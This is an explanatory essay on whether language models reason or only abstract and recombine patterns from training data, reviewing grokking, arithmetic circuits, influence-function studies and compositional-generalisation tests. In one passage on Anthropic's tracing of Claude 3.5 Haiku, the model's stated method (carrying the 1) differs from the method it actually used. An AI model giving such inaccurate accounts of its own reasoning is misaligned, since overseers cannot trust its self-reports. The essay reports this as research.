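# Can abstraction over training data explain apparently novel reasoning, and is the distinction meaningful?

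## The argument, the objection and the terms they use

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of human writing. The chatbots that came into wide use in 2022 run on such models. These models now solve some problems that previously had no known solution. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics.

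Researchers disagree about how a model reaches a correct answer that its training text did not contain. One explanation is that the model learned general patterns from the text and applied them in a new combination. Some conclude from this that the model does not reason. Others accept the explanation but reject that conclusion, because they think reasoning, in people as well, is the application of general patterns to new cases.

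### How training works

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units arranged in layers and joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number called a weight. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, engineers run the network over text and code, often trillions of words, and have it predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the result a "completion engine", which is good at producing plausible continuations but unreliable at following instructions.

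To turn this into a usable product, engineers first fine-tune the model on example conversations and worked solutions. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, something grades them, and an algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grade may come from a second model that has learned human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a program that checks the answer (Kempt and Lavie, 2026, *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*). Models trained this way usually write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer.

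The phrase "patterns from the data" is harder to apply to the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, because the model itself writes most of the text that shapes its weights, and the outside input is mostly a grade. Anyone who traces a model's abilities to its data therefore has to count these graded attempts as data too.

### Two tables for addition

Suppose a machine has to add any two strings of two digits, from 00 + 00 up to 99 + 99. It could store every answer in a table. There are 100 such strings, so the table would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries.

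It could also add column by column from the right, as schoolchildren do. Each step takes two digits and a carry (0 or 1), and gives a digit to write down and a new carry. A table for that step has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries. For 47 + 85, the entry for 7, 5 and no carry gives "write 2, carry 1". The entry for 4, 8 and a carry gives "write 3, carry 1". The last carry goes in front, and the answer is 132.

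The second table is fifty times smaller but covers far more sums. If the machine keeps going for twenty columns, the same 200 entries are enough to add any pair of twenty-digit strings. There are 10^40 such pairs, and almost none of them has ever appeared in writing. Even if every word in a ten-trillion-word corpus were a different twenty-digit sum, the corpus would cover one pair in 10^27.

These two tables illustrate the terms in the dispute. *Memorisation* is reproducing a stored example or answer, which succeeds only on that example and near copies of it. The 10,000-entry table is pure memorisation and has no entry for 147 + 285. An *abstraction* is a learned representation or procedure that ignores some details of its examples and so applies to cases not among them. The column procedure ignores which column it is working on and what the other digits are, so it also works on longer numbers.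 *Recombination* is producing an output by putting learned parts together in an arrangement absent from the training data. A twenty-digit sum takes twenty familiar look-ups in a sequence that no training example contained. *Compositional generalisation* is success on new combinations of parts that each occurred in training.

*Interpolation* is answering a case that lies among the training examples under a stated measure of similarity. If 47 + 85 is removed from the large table but its neighbours remain, averaging the answers for 46 + 85 (131) and 48 + 85 (133) gives the correct answer, 132, without carrying a digit. A method much weaker than the column procedure can therefore answer an unseen problem correctly, provided the problem has close neighbours.

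*Out-of-distribution* means unlike the training data in some stated respect, and the respect always needs naming. For a machine that has seen only two-digit sums, a twenty-digit sum is out-of-distribution in length. It is not so in the digits it uses or in the operation. This matters for what theory can promise. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) points out that the classical mathematical analyses of generalisation all assume new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. They can say something about a two-digit sum held back at random. They give no guarantee for twenty digits. (The choice of measure can also decide whether a case counts as interpolation at all: by the size of the numbers the long sum lies far outside the examples, and column by column it lies entirely among them.)

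### The argument

With those terms in place, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Training rewards compact regularities. Storing one example improves prediction on that example, while a rule common to many examples improves prediction on all of them.
2. A regularity that is good enough also gives correct answers in cases that the training data did not contain.
3. So a correct answer to a new problem does not show anything in the model beyond patterns from the data.
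4. Therefore the model is not reasoning.

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) probably has the clearest illustration of the first two steps. Chiang imagines compressing a file of a million worked sums as far as possible. The best method would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. That program would reproduce the million sums and solve any other sum too, so compressing the examples would also produce a general method.

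However, the pressure described in step 1 can fail to produce its result. A model with billions of weights could simply store 10,000 two-digit sums. Chiang's own example of a real model, GPT-3, partly succeeded. Released by OpenAI in 2020, it almost always added two-digit numbers correctly but managed only about ten per cent with five-digit numbers, and its mistakes suggested that it was not carrying the 1. Most of the sums it got right appeared nowhere on the Web, so it had not memorised them. It had something in between the two tables, which shows that a model can stop at many points between storing answers and having the rule. These figures don't establish what current models do, and Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which small networks did reach a fully general procedure.

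This bears on the words "good enough" in step 2. The two addition tables give the same answer to every two-digit sum and differ only on longer numbers, so testing a machine on those 10,000 two-digit cases can't show which one it is using. Success on familiar kinds of problem is therefore weak evidence of a general procedure. More informative evidence comes from problems that are out-of-distribution in a way the tester has chosen and can state.

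### "Came from the data" and "was in the data"

The "patterns from the data" in step 3 can produce answers that were not in the training text, as the addition example shows. Someone who had only the 10,000 two-digit sums could work out all 200 entries of the small table. The right-hand column shows each pair of digits without an incoming carry 100 times. The left-hand column shows each pair with an incoming carry 45 times, since 45 of the 100 possible right-hand pairs add up to ten or more. Those entries are also enough to find the sum of two particular twenty-digit numbers, although the data contained neither that sum nor any of similar length.

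The procedure goes beyond the examples in one respect. Two-digit sums don't determine how a third column behaves, so the learner has to assume that it behaves like the second. This assumption appears in none of the sums. It is part of the learner's method, which prefers the simpler rule. Saying that the procedure "came from the data" is therefore slightly generous even here, since the data supplied the entries but didn't establish that they apply to further columns.

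Real models, too, can produce an answer from text that does not contain it. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports estimates of which pretraining documents most influenced the outputs of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For three kinds of simple mathematical problem, they usually contained neither the answer nor the answers to the intermediate steps. They often demonstrated a method with formulae or code, and the same document tended to influence answers to many questions of one kind. The search covered 2.5 billion tokens, only part of the training data, so the mathematical answers could have been elsewhere. But the same search found answers to factual questions, so it is less likely to have missed the mathematical ones if they were in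 the text it covered.

Showing that an answer was absent from the corpus rules out memorisation of that answer but does not refute step 3. Even if the method can be traced to the corpus, that does not show that the model copied anything.

### Stochastic parrots

The sceptics' best-known slogan, "stochastic parrots", is older than most of the models in dispute. It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how probably they combine, with no reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. Their subject was the harm that very large models could do, for example by repeating the prejudices in their training text to readers who mistake fluent prose for considered speech. They argued that the training data consist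 of linguistic form alone, and that the resulting text has no communicative intent behind it.

The phrase has since come to stand for a broader claim about ability. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tests a strong version of that claim, that models can only match statistical patterns and cannot abstract or reason at all. The researchers described invented languages to several models, choosing combinations of features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so that following the patterns of ordinary text would often lead to a wrong answer. The models' outputs moved systematically in the direction the descriptions required, and some complex translations matched the answer key exactly, though performance varied between models. These results count against the strong version, but not against the 2021 point about communicative intent. They are also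 compatible with step 3, since following a described rule may itself be an abstraction that came from the data.

### The objection

The objection accepts steps 1 to 3 but denies that step 4 follows. If a child learns column addition from some worked sums and then adds two long numbers for the first time, most people would say the child worked out the answer. Yet steps 1 to 3 also describe the child, who learned a compact regularity from examples and used it to get the right answer in a new case. On this view, the three steps describe reasoning, and it is a mistake to offer them as an alternative to it. Step 4 needs a further premise, that applying patterns from data is not reasoning, and the first three steps don't support that premise.

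Kempt and Lavie hold that a model can learn reasoning as a behaviour, by imitating and refining what successful reasoners do, without fully understanding the concepts involved. They do not claim that the result equals human reasoning, and they attribute its brittleness to a lack of common sense and of contact with the world. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, present evidence that people's everyday reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching.

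Sceptics have candidates for the missing premise. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) likens asking a model who was the first person on the Moon to asking how a sentence about that person most commonly continues. It treats written-out reasoning steps in the same way, as an imitation of how people set out their reasoning that happens to go along with correct solutions. The comparison is fair as an account of pretraining, but as a full account of what the trained model does, it risks what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is inferring from "training minimised errors in next-token prediction" that "all the model does is predict tokens". A training objective describes how a system came about, and many different internal procedures could serve it.

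Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, offers a more exact premise. He treats a model as a function from a stretch of text to probabilities for the next token. To count as reasoning, the model must give nearly the same probabilities when the input is reworded without changing its logic, and must give a conclusion that follows by a logical rule a probability close to 1. Nothing in training enforces either property. Where they hold, they reflect regularities in the data, so Højer concludes that models perform "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample, rather than "reasoning". But a machine that learned the 200-entry table from examples and applied it without error would meet both requirements perfectly for addition. Højer's opponents can say that this is enough. He objects that nothing guarantees the two properties, and counting correct sums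 cannot settle whether reasoning needs such a guarantee.

The debate mixes an empirical question with a conceptual one. The empirical question is whether abstraction and recombination are enough to produce the answers that models give. If they are, the conceptual question is whether producing answers that way is reasoning.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, disputes the empirical point. He hypothesizes that models answer by inexactly recalling text that resembles reasoning, and that they mostly haven't learned the general procedure. He calls this approximate retrieval. In the example, he would doubt that models have the 200-entry table. Testing them on longer sums, or the equivalent in other fields, could show whether he is right, but Højer's complaint would stand whatever the result. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta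 Magazine that one wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. On that view, the first question matters far more than the second.

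## How training on examples produces a general procedure

Kambhampati's hypothesis is about what happens inside a model, and test scores are only indirect evidence of that. With a very small network, researchers can inspect the weights and work out the procedure the network uses, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. The best understood case is a network that learned a form of addition.

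### Addition on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do addition modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. If a sum is 113 or more, you subtract 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

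The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer has attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and blocks of simple units called neurons, which process it. This one had a single layer with 4 attention heads and 512 neurons. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicated that the symbols had an order, such as 5 coming after 4, so the network could learn any order only from the worked sums.

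The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had only memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had first reported this delayed improvement in *Grokking*, the paper that gave it its name. They also found that networks with fewer training examples needed more training before they improved in this way.

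### Numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network represented each number as a set of angles. Each angle is like the position of a pointer on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. To represent the number *a*, the pointer starts at the top and moves *k* × *a* marks round the dial, where *k* is a whole number fixed for that dial. The network relied on five such dials, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

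For 100 + 50, the pointer on the first dial moves 1,400 marks for the 100 (12 full turns and 44 marks), then 700 marks for the 50 (6 full turns and 22 marks), and ends at mark 66. For the correct answer, 37, the pointer moves 518 marks (4 full turns and 66 marks) and ends at the same mark. Full turns don't change where the pointer ends, just as multiples of 113 don't change the sum.

The network stores a pointer's position as two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle, and it can't simply add these. Trigonometry supplies the missing step. If *w* stands for 2π*k*/113, the number *a* has the angle *wa*, and

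cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

So multiplying the coordinates of the two numbers and then adding or subtracting the products gives the coordinates of their sum. On the first dial, 100 has the coordinates (−0.768, 0.640) and 50 has (0.341, 0.940). The two identities give (−0.864, −0.504), the coordinates of 37.

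The network then scores every possible answer *c* by computing cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), again from products of coordinates. The score is 1 when *c* is correct and lower otherwise. One dial would be a poor judge. On the first dial 37 scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 marks come to 112, one mark short of a full turn. On the dial with *k* = 35, however, 45 scores −0.99. If all five dials counted equally, 37 would score 5 in total and 45 about 1.4. (The real network gives the dials somewhat different weights.)

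The researchers also interfered with the network to test whether the regular patterns in its weights were a by-product of some other method. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output raised its error significantly, while removing everything except the five reduced its error by 70 per cent. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulae fitted to it, and accuracy did not change. These results would be hard to explain if the network were using a different method.

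### Why the general solution replaced the stored answers

Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, but the procedure behind it had developed gradually. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did on its training pairs without the five frequencies at different points in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network learned those pairs without using the frequencies. From then until pass 9,400, it relied on the frequencies more and more for the training pairs, while its error on unseen pairs stayed flat. That error dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost the stored answers.

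Someone testing the network at pass 9,000 would have concluded from its poor scores that it had only memorised. The general circuit was already there, but the stored answers were presumably still interfering with it. The previous section's addition tables illustrated the opposite error, since success on familiar problems can make a system seem more general than it is.

The change depended on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. A weight keeps its size only if prediction errors keep pushing it back up. Once the network gets every training pair right, those errors are tiny, so the shrinkage largely determines which of two equally accurate solutions the network keeps. Memorising requires adjusting the weights for each of the 3,830 pairs. The circuit uses the same weights for all pairs, so it can produce the same answers with smaller weights overall. The sum of the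 squared weights fell while the circuit was forming and fell sharply as the memorised answers disappeared.

The networks took much longer to generalise with less weight decay, and never did so without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions). But with enough training pairs, the delay disappeared and error fell on seen and unseen pairs together.

This qualifies the first step of the sceptical argument, that training rewards compact regularities. Rewarding correct prediction was not enough for these networks to learn the general rule from a limited set of examples. They learned it largely because the engineers also penalised large weights. Nanda and colleagues mention other researchers who think that a quirk of the training algorithm can act as a similar, hidden penalty. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also explain the delay by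 the size of the weights, since networks with large weights can fit the training examples perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Using this idea, they produced the delay in tasks with images, text and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found the delay in linear regression and other statistical methods. They suggest that it may be possible wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

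The finished network has an abstraction in the sense used here, because it answers nearly 9,000 pairs that were not in its training data by a procedure that treats all pairs alike. But the test was mild. Each number appeared as the first term of about 34 training pairs, so an unseen pair was a new combination of familiar numbers, which the previous section called compositional generalisation. The network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, so it could not add modulo 127 without retraining.

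A teacher would not have chosen this procedure, and such networks can also learn others. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work in which researchers found some networks that did modular addition by a different method, which they nicknamed "pizza", and others that ran several methods in parallel.

Multiplication modulo 113 at first seemed much messier, because the same analysis found a dense mixture of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the analysis. In arithmetic modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, so one can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. A mathematical tool suited to multiplication again revealed a clean pattern in the network's weights and showed that the network was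 converting multiplication into addition. A failure to find a tidy algorithm can therefore mean that the researchers used the wrong analysis, a possibility that also applies to larger models, where the evidence is less tidy.

### Arithmetic in large language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the procedure behind arithmetic in four language models that had no special arithmetic training. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. To find which components mattered, they ran the model on one problem, such as "226 − 68 =", and on an unrelated one, such as "21 + 17 =". They then repeated the first run, replacing one component's activity with its activity from the second run, and measured how much the answer shifted.

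About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of each layer's neurons, were enough to produce the correct answers. Most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One was active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the probability of every result in that range. Others responded when a number was even, or when the result left a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. Nikankin and colleagues call these patterns heuristics, and the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

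Crude rules can determine an exact answer if there are enough of them. Suppose a model is calculating 226 − 68. One group of neurons promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results that end in 8, and a third promotes results from 140 to 165. The correct answer, 158, is the only result that all three promote.

To check that the model depended on these neurons, the researchers switched off one type of heuristic at a time. Accuracy on problems where that heuristic applied fell by 29 per cent on average, from a starting point of 95 per cent, and it fell less on other problems. The other heuristics presumably accounted for the remaining accuracy. In normal use, the problems the model got wrong had more relevant heuristics on average than the problems it got right, but their combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker.

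The heuristics also developed differently from the modular addition circuit. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 of its training to the end at step 143,000. The heuristics accumulated gradually, and they were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest version. The researchers found no general circuit that later replaced them. A language model has to predict all kinds of text, so perfecting three-digit subtraction may improve its predictions very little once rough rules get most answers right, though no experiment here tests that explanation.

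In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two results give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

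The exact path resembles the small table in the previous section. The model has memorised entries for pairs of final digits, much as children do. It doesn't need to carry because the estimate replaces that step, and the estimate only has to be accurate to within about five. But when asked how it got the answer, the model produced an explanation that involved carrying the 1. It had evidently learned to produce that explanation separately from learning to add, so the explanation is poor evidence of the method it used.

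The entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. In a list of astronomical measurements, it helped to predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In an academic citation, it helped to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume from the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The same component helps with sums, astronomical measurements and citations, so it has left out much of the detail of the examples it was learned from.

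### Is a set of heuristics an abstraction?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. By the definition used here, however, each heuristic is a small abstraction. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 ignores everything about a subtraction except roughly where its result falls, so it applies to thousands of subtractions, whether or not they occurred in the training text. The set as a whole is an abstraction too. There are about half a million additions of two whole numbers with a result of at most 1,000, and a few thousand neurons handle most of the ones the model gets right. (Each neuron draws on thousands of weights, so this comparison does not exclude a fair amount of storage.)

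The set of heuristics is still much less general than the column procedure, which also consists of memorised facts but has a rule for using them in order. The heuristics all contribute to the answer at once, and a neuron that promotes results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a twenty-digit sum. A set of heuristics can therefore be a real abstraction over the range in which it developed and still fail outside it. Kambhampati is right about these models to the extent that Nikankin and colleagues found no general procedure for arithmetic. But using overlapping numerical rules is also very different from recalling a similar piece of text.

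Other researchers doubt that the heuristics are as disorderly as they look. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) presents evidence that three language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve that circles as it advances. To add, the models combine two helices into the helix for the sum, much as the small network combined its dials. At some layers, a description with 9 adjustable numbers matched the model's internal activity better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. Nikankin and colleagues discuss earlier evidence of such wave-like features but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

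*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that many heuristics are fragments of circuits that handle one digit each. A neuron that responds to results leaving a remainder of 4 on division by 5 is sensitive to the last digit, because such results end in 4 or 9. A neuron that responds to results between 200 and 290 is sensitive to the higher digits. On this reading, the neurons are parts of a structured procedure that looks like a bag of separate rules when they are studied one at a time. The evidence is preliminary and comes from a small exploratory analysis.

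*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compares the two kinds of account and concludes that a unified explanation is still missing. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether models use the same heuristic neurons for arithmetic presented as symbols, word problems and computer code. It cites earlier evidence that models solve word problems by first forming a representation of the required operation, which stays the same when the wording changes, and then calculating. If that is right, models may calculate with a collection of separate heuristics but represent the operation in a fairly abstract way.

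Some evidence from outside arithmetic points to orderly internal steps. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how an 8-billion-parameter Llama model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons that represented intermediate steps, such as the state, and they could change the model's answer by altering them. This agreed with earlier results from Anthropic's researchers, who had used a different model and method. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku received a pregnant patient's symptoms and had to suggest what else to ask her. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the word did not appear in the question, and so did features for a rival diagnosis. The preeclampsia features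 then led the model to suggest asking about visual disturbances. In other medical questions, Anthropic's researchers found many heuristics working in parallel, some less medically sound than others.

The arithmetic experiments on language models share two limits. They mostly test answers given immediately, with no chain of thought, so they don't show what a model can do when it writes out a long sum in steps. Their results may also depend on how the model splits numbers into tokens. Llama3-8B treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, which hides the individual digits that the column procedure works on. Nikankin and colleagues think that models with one token per digit might behave differently.

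### Tracing answers back to documents

Circuits show what a model does with a question but not which texts taught it to do so. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, whose main finding appeared in the previous section, approaches the question from the side of the data. The ideal experiment would delete one document from the training data, train the whole model again and see how its answer changed. With millions of documents this is impossible, so the researchers estimated the result with a mathematical tool called an influence function. For a document *x* it is

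influence(*x*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights. The last term, ∇*L*(*x*, θ), describes how training on the document changes each weight. The first, ∇*f*(θ), describes how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the answer. The matrix **H** in the middle describes how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the weights. A document has a large positive influence if training on it changes the weights that matter for the answer, in the direction that makes the answer more probable. For a model with 7 billion weights, **H** would have 49 quintillion entries, so the researchers had to approximate it. To check the method, they removed the most influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and trained it again. Its accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

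The researchers tested two models from Cohere and ranked 5 million documents for each question. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, which came in groups that required the same procedure with different numbers. The smaller model solved two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 and found the slope of the line through two points. The larger one found slopes and solved linear equations.

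As the previous section reported, mathematical questions of the same kind, such as those about slopes, tended to share influential documents, while most factual questions did not. The slope questions' similar wording might have caused the overlap, so the researchers wrote similarly worded control questions that required no reasoning. These mostly showed no overlap, though the researchers traced some of the original effect to the way the steps were laid out.

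They also checked whether the 500 most influential documents for each question contained its answer. For the smaller model, they found the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. But documents showing how to calculate a slope were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One contained JavaScript that calculated the equation of a line through any two points. Code was far more common among the influential documents than in the training data as a whole.

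This evidence is limited by the sample of 2.5 billion tokens. If the full training data came to 2.5 trillion tokens, the sample would hold about one document in a thousand, and an answer that appeared in ten documents would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being in the sample. A sample like this is useful for finding common and influential kinds of document, such as explanations of slope, but it can't rule out that a rare document elsewhere contained the exact answer.

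For the simplest sums this hardly matters. Statements like 7 − 4 = 3 are so common that any large sample will include them, and the researchers found such steps in their sample for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, though the documents containing them were not among the most influential. For slopes and linear equations, they found answers to only three steps in the part of the sample they searched. The claim that the models had the answers available but relied on other documents is therefore well supported for arithmetic, but much less so for slopes and linear equations. The researchers acknowledge that rare documents outside the sample could reverse their conclusion, but they think this unlikely, partly because the documents they did find were so clearly relevant.

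The study also did not account for the influence of fine-tuning, and it does not show what the models learned from the influential documents. A document that explains slopes could have helped the models learn a general procedure or just another useful heuristic.

### Matching on structure

Most language lacks the exact rules of arithmetic. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, tested how well language models can interpret a text from its structure when most of its meaning is missing. In the manner of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", they replaced the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and so on) with invented words unrelated to the originals. They kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "if", and endings such as "-ed". They then asked models to translate the result into ordinary English.

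One passage came from a sports article published on the day of the test, so the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not have seen it in training. The article said a player had recorded 88 receptions for 884 yards, which the test changed to "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". The model recovered the receptions, the yards and a one-year, $12 million deal. It also identified two of the invented words as standing for American football teams, but it chose the wrong teams. It nearly reversed the article's point by turning the player's years of "relative mediocrity" into years of steady growth.

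A Reddit post shows how the matching can go wrong. The writer asked whether a Dutch bacon sold near the sandwich meats was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's model o3 produced a post about whether the flavouring MSG was safe to eat. Both posts had a puzzled shopper, a label read too late and conflicting advice, but o3 got the food and the country wrong. When the researchers restored just the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef, which is very close to the original.

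These translations rely on abstractions of the kind defined earlier. To recognise that "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" describes a man doing something to an object, a reader has to use a pattern that does not depend on the particular words. A model that had stored only particular sentences would have no match for it. However, the model still guesses the missing words from what usually appears in such places, so its translation can be fluent and coherent but wrong.

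Besides its structure, the sports passage kept its numbers and its dollar sign, which strongly suggest football. In another test the researchers replaced every content word in a passage about American law with the word BLANK, and Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the general argument, that federal law overrides state law. It also named Massachusetts, as the original did. The state can't be inferred from grammar, so the model was probably drawing on something it had read, either the passage itself, which had been published earlier, or other texts about similar disputes. But it wrote about warnings on cigarette packets where the original had labels on hearing aids. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas report that no model ever recovered the hearing aids, and they take this as a sign that the models were reconstructing the passage rather than recalling it whole.

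Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas present these translations as illustrations and say that a full account of their results will follow. They also scored translations of 150 other passages, from fiction, podcasts and scripts, but they used a rough measure of similarity in meaning that does not count how many details were right. The examples show that models can sometimes do this with text they have never seen, but not how often they succeed. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude more broadly that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, not a mere substitute for it. The translations support their view of how much pattern matching can do, but were not designed to test whether it can also keep to a rule when the familiar patterns point to a different answer.

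## How learned parts combine into answers absent from the training data

A numerical heuristic or sentence pattern can contribute to a new answer only if the model can combine it with parts that never accompanied it in training. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave a reason to doubt that neural networks could do this.

### Systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn observed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that mental abilities come in related groups. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity and explained it by supposing that thoughts consist of reusable symbols arranged according to rules. On this account, a mind with the symbols and the rule for one of these sentences has everything it needs for the other.

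A neural network has no such rule built in. It can be trained to handle the first sentence but not the second, so if a network handles both, its architecture doesn't explain why. A network might learn to behave like a system of symbols and rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that it would then be only one way of running such a system, and that the symbols and rules would still explain its behavior.

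The argument combines a prediction that networks will tend to fail on new combinations with a demand for an explanation when they succeed. Experiments can test only the prediction. Højer's complaint that nothing in training guarantees logical consistency resembles the demand.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested it thirty years later in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They created SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands paired with the actions they call for. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "walk left" means turning left and then walking. When they trained recurrent networks, which predate the transformer, on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the networks carried out more than 99 per cent of the rest correctly.

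Lake and Baroni then removed every command containing "jump" from the training data except the bare command "jump". The training data still included "walk twice", "run twice" and many similar commands, but the best network got only about 1 per cent of commands like "jump twice" right. The figure was about 90 per cent when "turn left" was the command that appeared only on its own. The action of turning left still occurred in many other training examples, since commands like "walk left" require it, whereas the action of jumping occurred in just one. Networks trained on sequences of up to 22 actions produced only about a fifth of longer sequences correctly.

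In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported much better results after changing how they trained the network. They gave a small transformer a stream of miniature languages, each with a few worked examples and some new phrases to interpret. If "dax" stands for a red circle and "dax fep" for three red circles, then "zup fep" should mean three of whatever "zup" stands for. The same words meant something else in the next language, so memorising what "dax" meant was no use, whereas learning to work out meanings from the examples and combine them helped in every language.

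On a language new to both, 25 people answered correctly about 81 per cent of the time and the network about 82 per cent. The match is partly by design, because the network was also trained on the kinds of mistake people make. The same method nearly eliminated errors on the "jump" test, but the network failed on SCAN's longer sequences, which its training had not prepared it for.

Lake and Baroni regard this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. It refutes the prediction that networks can't be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still point out that the systematicity came from the training, not the architecture, since the same kind of network lacks it after ordinary training. The result matters to the dispute about language models because it shows that a network can learn to combine things as a skill separate from knowing the things it combines.

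### Counting the combinations

Language models train on so much text that a combination of skills that looks new to a tester may still have appeared somewhere in it. Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal (2023) argued in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that most combinations of several skills cannot have appeared in the training data, because there are too many possible combinations.

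Suppose that writing draws on 1,000 distinct skills, such as using a metaphor or drawing a particular kind of inference. The number of different sets of five is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ÷ 120 ≈ 8.25 × 10^12

If each set can occur with any of 1,000 topics, there are about 8.25 × 10^15 cases. Pretraining datasets contain around 10^13 tokens, or 10^11 passages of 100 tokens. Even if every passage contained a different case, the corpus would cover only one case in 82,500. A model that does well on randomly chosen cases must therefore be producing combinations absent from its training data.

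Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) built a test called *Skill-Mix* on this idea. It picks several skills and a topic at random, then asks a model for a short text on that topic that uses all the skills. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did reasonably well with five skills, and they took this as a sign that it was more than a stochastic parrot.

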